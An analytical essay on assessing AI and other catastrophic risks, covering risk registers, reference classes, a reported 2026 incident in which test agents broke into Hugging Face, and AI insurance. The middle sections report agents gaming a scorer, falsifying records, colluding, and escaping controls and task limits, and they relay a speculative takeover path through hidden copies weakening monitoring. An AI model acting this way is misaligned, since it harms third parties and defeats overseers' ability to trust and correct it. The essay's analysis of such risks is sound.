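A longer assessment period raises the likelihood of a supereruption, even though the volcano is no more dangerous. Over five years, a supereruption is far down in Britain's lowest likelihood band, and officials could reasonably rule it out as a highly unlikely version of a volcanic eruption. Over 30 years, it reaches the boundary of the next band.

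AI is harder to dismiss on these grounds. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for the century were spread evenly, the chance in any five-year period would be about 0.5%, in the second band. On the superforecasters' estimate, it would be about 0.02%, in the lowest band. The true risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, because it depends on when someone builds a superintelligence. Officials who expected one in eight years would see almost no chance of an AI catastrophe within five, however dangerous they thought a superintelligence would be.

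Officials can answer that they update the register regularly, so they will add a hazard once it is close enough. This is reasonable if five years is long enough to prepare. Five years may be enough to build up medical stockpiles, but governments could need much longer to develop a way of deflecting asteroids or to negotiate a treaty on AI.

### How jurisdiction removes a hazard

The United Kingdom's 2025 register has no entry for asteroids. The chance of a 30-metre asteroid hitting Earth in five years is about 4.9%, which would easily pass the British test for likelihood if officials counted impacts anywhere in the world. But the United Kingdom covers only about 0.05% of the earth's surface, so its chance of a direct hit in that period is about 1 in 40,000.

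Officials score mainly domestic effects, even when a disaster happens abroad. In the UK Government's 2026 guide, "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" has an impact score of 4, while a failure of the water supply has a 5. Those scores may be correct for Britain, but they would be clearly wrong as a comparison of global harm.

This limit is reasonable for a government protecting its own citizens with its own money, but it leads every country to undervalue global hazards. Suppose a programme costing 10 billion dollars would remove a 1% chance of a 10-trillion-dollar global loss. The expected benefit is 100 billion dollars, ten times the cost. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output, so if it bore the same share of the loss, its benefit would be only 3 billion dollars. It would refuse to fund the programme by itself, and so would most other countries.

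The American Act avoids this problem by covering harm to civilization worldwide. FEMA's ordinary national assessment covers effects on the United States, so Congress had to pass a separate law to get a global list.

### How a demand for evidence removes a hazard

New entries in the British register often follow an event, although its rules don't require a hazard to have happened before. The 2026 edition added "digital resilience failure" after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and a cyberattack on water systems after reports of real attacks. Before 2023, the register's pandemic scenario was an illness like influenza. Officials had expected that planning for it would also prepare the country for other respiratory diseases, but they changed their methods after Covid-19.

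Learning from events is sensible as long as the first one is survivable. CrowdStrike's faulty update provided a lesson while doing little harm compared with a longer outage. But the evidence needed to justify an entry would come too late for a hazard that might do little damage before causing the worst outcome, as the Oxford respondents apparently believed of superintelligence.

The officials' best defence of their lists' limits is that they choose a representative set of risks and prepare for the consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land and failures of essential services. A hospital needs a generator whether a storm, a cyberattack or an unforeseen hazard has cut off its electricity. These preparations may therefore partly cover a hazard that is missing from the list. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to layers of defence.

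How much general emergency planning helps depends on the size of the disaster. Emergency teams and stockpiles would help if an AI system disabled the power grid for a week, and planners would not need to know that AI was the cause. They would help little against a superintelligence that kept attacking, or one that had also disabled the government in charge of the response. Nearly all protection against that hazard has to come from prevention, which depends on knowing the cause.

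## Superintelligence and the insurance of AI

A disaster is easier to prevent when people have seen something similar go wrong. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's computers during a test at OpenAI, although nobody had told them to. Insurers were already rewriting their policies because of AI. Both developments are reasons to ask again whether a flawed superintelligence is an unprecedented kind of hazard, and whether underwriters treat AI as a computer risk or as something new.

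### Sorting AI by power and agency

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) sorts AI catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by whose choices lead to the disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to become more powerful over time, so the level of power suggests how long people have to prepare. Knowing whose choices could lead to a disaster suggests whom to watch. The paper covers only disasters that kill everyone or end civilization.

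The last column of this table is not theirs:

| Level | What the AI is like | Examples of catastrophes | Real cases by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Very good in some fields, but does not improve itself | An accident in critical infrastructure, swarms of killer drones | Many small accidents, such as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 |
| Young AI | Slightly more capable than people, and improves itself | An AI causes a disaster in order to escape, or kills people to gain power | Escape from controls, but no catastrophe |
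| Mature AI | Controls the earth, or later the galaxy | An AI turns everything into paperclips, or two AIs fight a cold war | None |

The young level has several stages, in which the AI starts to improve itself, turns against its makers, remains confined for a while, and then hides on the internet until it is strong enough to take over. OpenAI's agents came closest to the hiding stage, since they reached the internet and stayed active for days before the company understood what they were doing. But they had not first improved themselves or rebelled to gain power. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that an AI might skip some stages. The agents' escape was also early, since the survey they used for dates gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061.

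Turchin and Denkenberger's classes of agency include human error, human malice and people who knowingly take a risk for profit. Other classes cover an AI with the wrong goals, several agents whose interaction causes harm, and an AI with no goals of its own that gives bad advice. Another covers catastrophes that happen because no AI existed to prevent them. They accept that most accidents combine several errors, but think that there is usually one main contributor. The July break-in had at least three plausible main contributors: weak security, agents with the wrong goals, and the agents' influence on one another.

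The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at MIT, codes risks by entity (whether a person or an AI causes the harm), intent (whether the harm is deliberate) and timing (whether it comes before or after the system's release). The July break-in would be coded as AI, intentional and before release, and so would a superintelligence that deliberately killed everyone while its makers were still testing it. The three codes therefore don't show whether a hazard has happened before or how widely its harm would spread, but they do help a company decide whether to spend money on testing or on monitoring after release.

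### The dispute over precedents

People who fear superintelligence often argue that newcomers with some advantage have many times taken control of a place from far more numerous inhabitants. Hernán Cortés led a small force that defeated the far more populous Aztec Empire, with the help of peoples the Aztecs had subjected. The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India. Rats and tree snakes introduced to islands drove native species to extinction. Another analogy is with revolutionary movements. They began with very different aims, but most first seized the army, the police and the newspapers, because power is useful for almost any aim.

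These cases show that small groups can take over large societies, but not how often they do, because a list of successful takeovers leaves out the failures. The Norse, for example, reached North America around the year 1000 with iron weapons, which the people living there did not have, but soon left.

To estimate a frequency, one has to count the failures too. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, did this in 2023 with reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to. The table gives the weighted averages for several of them:

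| Reference class | What the figure measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Species that encountered a much more capable one, such as humans | Share that became extinct | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | Chance of extinction | 0.005% |

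Depending on how one combines the classes, the average chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. For the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, the averages range from 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff presents these figures as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust them.

The figure for inventions is a good example of how much depends on judgement. No invention has caused human extinction, so the simple frequency is zero. Freitas-Groff instead uses a standard statistical assumption that gives, after *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions,

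chance of extinction from the next one = 0.5 / (n + 1)

If 81 past inventions count as threatening, the chance is about 0.6%, but if only seven do, it is about 6%. Another common starting assumption gives 1/(n + 2) for n inventions, which is about 1.2% for 81, twice as high. The result therefore depends on the starting assumption and on which inventions the person counting considers threatening. The record of past inventions is also subject to an observation selection effect.

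Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep answering with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. The more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be.

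A deeper objection is that an agent more capable than humans has no true analogue. Cortés, like the people he conquered, needed food, sleep and allies, and his opponents could learn to use his weapons. A superintelligence might have none of these limits, or might have no wish for power. This is a good reason not to treat any of these frequencies as the probability of an AI catastrophe. It weakens the historical cases less if people use them only as evidence that a stronger party doesn't need superior numbers.

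### The break-in at Hugging Face

The evidence from July 2026 concerns AI itself. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what about 1,200 of them did instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with another research group, Redwood Research.

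The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, divided up the work and passed projects to agents with more time left. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the group.

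According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the attack, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in.

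METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They had about 1,300 very long records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made repeated mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR says it can't rule out that they misled the investigators.

### Which parts of the hazard now have a precedent

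The table compares the break-in with the usual account of a flawed superintelligence:

| Part of the feared hazard | Did it happen in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| The AI pursues a goal that its makers did not intend | Yes, it tried to deceive a scorer |
| It gets past the controls on it | Yes |
| Many copies cooperate | Yes, in their hundreds |
| It hides what it is doing | Partly, since about 7% of the records contained falsified actions |
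| It seeks lasting power | No, the agents were trying to pass a test |
| People are unable to stop it | No, Hugging Face cut off its access and OpenAI shut down the test |
| It harms people worldwide | No |

The entry on hiding needs explanation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They falsified records to fool the automated scorer, and the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials. But a person checking the agents' work would have read the same records.

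The break-in is evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, the first factor in the formula that multiplies it by the chances of global spread and of extinction. Before July, people could reasonably doubt that AI agents would escape from a well-funded laboratory and attack strangers while pursuing a goal nobody had given them. The break-in provides very little evidence about whether such agents could go on to defeat every attempt to stop them. That would require the greater-than-human ability that defines a superintelligence, so a flawed superintelligence is still unprecedented in kind, although some of the steps that might lead to one now have precedents.

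A broader definition of the hazard, as AI that escapes control and does harm, would make the break-in a small example of it, as the Tunguska explosion was of an asteroid impact. A global version would then be unprecedented only in scale. This definition is useful for prevention, because the same mistakes in training and security could lead to both small and global failures. It is less useful for estimating probabilities, because nobody knows whether small and large AI failures are related as regularly as small and large asteroids, which obey the same physics.

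In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives the personal view that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the break-in "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra thinks the next step would be for agents to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, which they could probably do within six months. The copies could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company handed more of its work to AI. Cotra concedes that the July agents were not trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term.

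The comparison with earlier cheating is informative because those cases mostly involved single agents altering a test or opening an answer file. The 50% figure is harder to interpret, because it implies that the remaining steps are no larger than those already taken. Taking control of a company that is looking for intruders could be much harder than entering an unsuspecting one.

The mathematician Ann Dooms takes nearly the opposite view. According to a summary of an article by Dooms from VUB, the Brussels university where Dooms is a professor, the article blames serious technical blunders and complains that treating the agents like people shields those blunders from scrutiny. The isolated environment did have security flaws, and the agents used Hugging Face passwords that someone had left exposed on the internet. But these security failures don't explain why hundreds of agents exploited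 them. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorized messages had both become more common during training, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. Better security would have stopped this attack, but it would not have removed the tendency behind it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Such a log would give insurers the beginning of a loss record for misbehaving agents. However, most entries would involve little or no financial loss. Even in the Hugging Face break-in, the damage disclosed by late July was limited, according to Scientific American.

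### A computer risk or a new one

Insurers disagree about how to classify AI risk, and the classification can differ between the victim of an attack and the company running the AI agent responsible. For a victim such as Hugging Face, the attack is mostly a computer risk. Stewarts explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorized access whether a person or a machine is responsible. The company running the agent is less well protected, because its own cyber policy may not cover attacks on others and its insurance against professional errors generally pays only if the company did something wrong. Dooms's view would help a victim's lawyers, because a blunder is easier to sue over than an agent's unexpected behaviour.

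Other kinds of insurance increasingly treat AI as a separate hazard to exclude. Most older policies do not mention AI, so they cover the harm it does by default, just as property policies once covered NotPetya. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* sets out what they remove:

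- The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.
- A narrower one excludes only defamation and similar harms.
- The third excludes injury and damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to use these forms. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, July 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk.

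Berkley's exclusion is so broad that it puts predictive text in the same class as a superintelligence. Similarly, US federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI since September 2026, which makes the label useless for sorting hazards. A broad exclusion can also work against the insurer, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it.

Exclusions appeal to insurers because they require no estimate of probability, so a hazard with no loss record is as easy to exclude as one with a long history. Insurers especially fear that a single model will fail for thousands of customers at once, an accumulation problem they already have with shared software. An insurer that had never asked its customers which models they used would not know it was exposed to such a failure.

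Brokers have resisted broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the head of the broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has a commercial interest in this. But Doyle is probably right, because as more software includes some AI, it will become harder to say which losses do not arise from it.

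A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to 50 million dollars. It also reports estimates that the largest AI companies may face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though the estimates come from specialist AI insurers, who would like to sell more cover. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo, one of those insurers, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest losses, as others have proposed for cyberattacks.

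Insurers often price these policies by testing the model in simulations and counting its errors. This is a sensible way to estimate common errors, but estimating rare ones takes an enormous number of tests. If a model makes no serious error in *n* independent tests, an insurer can be 95% confident only that the model's true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. The insurer would need about three million tests without a serious error to be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million.

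The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must behave the same way when it suspects it is being tested. The July agents spent days trying to mislead a scorer during a test, so an insurer that relies on automated scoring has particular reason to worry.

The strongest claims for making AI a separate class of insurance come from people who sell services for it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, interviews Erin Kenneally, whose new company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If the figure is right, an underwriter can't judge a customer's AI risk from its passwords and backups. But many AI incidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice,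 involve no intruder, so defences against intruders would not be expected to prevent them. An intruder did attack Hugging Face, and ordinary precautions with passwords would have made that attack harder.

The case against a separate class is that the injuries are familiar. In an example from National Law Review, an AI system that takes notes for a doctor records something false, the doctor misses it, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. The doctor's ordinary malpractice insurance should pay, since the doctor overlooked the error. Coverage is less clear if the false note triggers a prescription without anyone reading it, because there may be no human error to insure.

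Both arguments are reasonable because they concern different tasks. An insurer can usually decide who pays by sorting a loss by the injury, so AI rarely needs a class of its own. But the insurer has to sort by cause, and count every policy that depends on the same AI model, to find out how much it could lose at once.

### Dark speculation

To price AI catastrophes before they happen, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Zhou and colleagues had already invented scenarios for computer disasters, but proposed judging them only by their plausibility.

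The idea is modelled on an American government programme for terrorism insurance. The programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the hour and the wind. No such attack has ever happened there, but an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a cycle that can continue indefinitely:

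1. An agency, which could be a government body, a nonprofit or an insurer, writes a story in which a chain of events leads to a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile they revise their estimates for catastrophes that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figure, and then writes another story.

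They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second. This is meant to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

The mathematics comes from insurance. If catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and the average loss from each is ξ, then

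average yearly loss = λ × ξ

Suppose underwriters estimate that an AI disaster has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year and would cost 50 billion dollars. The average loss is 100 million dollars a year. The standard deviation is about 2.2 billion dollars, or 22 times the average, because the loss is zero in almost every year and enormous in the others. The full model, a Lévy process, also includes small, gradual changes in risk, which the scenario exercise omits by design.

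To measure the benefit of writing scenarios, Carpenter and colleagues compare this estimate with that of an analyst who does not write them and has only a probability π of thinking of the disaster anyway:

analyst's error = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

If π is 30%, the analyst's estimate is 70 million dollars a year too low on average. The agency should keep commissioning scenarios as long as the expected benefit of the next one, including any ideas for preventing the disaster, exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it.

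This formula is weak because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true average loss. If the real chance of the disaster were 1 in 50,000, the true average loss would be 1 million dollars a year. An analyst who had never thought of the disaster would underestimate the loss by 1 million, while the underwriters would overestimate it by 99 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates, but at first assume that these errors average out to zero. There is no reason to expect this for a hazard that has never happened.

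They consider that frightening stories might produce exaggerated estimates. Their main safeguard is to keep the writers and underwriters independent, so that underwriters can give a vivid story a probability close to zero. This is an advantage over a survey in which the people who worry most about a hazard also estimate its probability. Independence would not help if the underwriters were as frightened as the writers, or if they dismissed anything unprecedented.

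The terrorism programme is also a less encouraging precedent than it seems, because it mainly asks insurers to estimate the size of the loss. The probability is much harder to estimate, and even a real case leaves it very uncertain. If capable agents have existed for two years and there has been one break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the model's estimated rate is one every two years, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

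The more exactly a story specifies the place, date and method, the less likely it is to come true. Underwriters would therefore have to estimate the chance of each family of similar disasters, and someone would have to make sure that the families did not overlap.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their model treats disasters as independent, but real ones cluster, since one newly discovered weakness may lead to a series of attacks. Scenario writers are likely to imagine variations on what they already know, and a dangerous AI system might study the published scenarios and choose something nobody had thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although that would make it harder for researchers and insurers to share what they learn.

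The method looks most promising for disasters that an insurer could survive, such as a fault in a widely used model or another break-in by agents. Underwriters could calculate the losses from their existing policies and gradually correct their probability estimates as smaller incidents occurred. They would have no policies or claims to draw on for a superintelligence that killed everyone, so their estimate would be another expert opinion, and their expertise is in other hazards.
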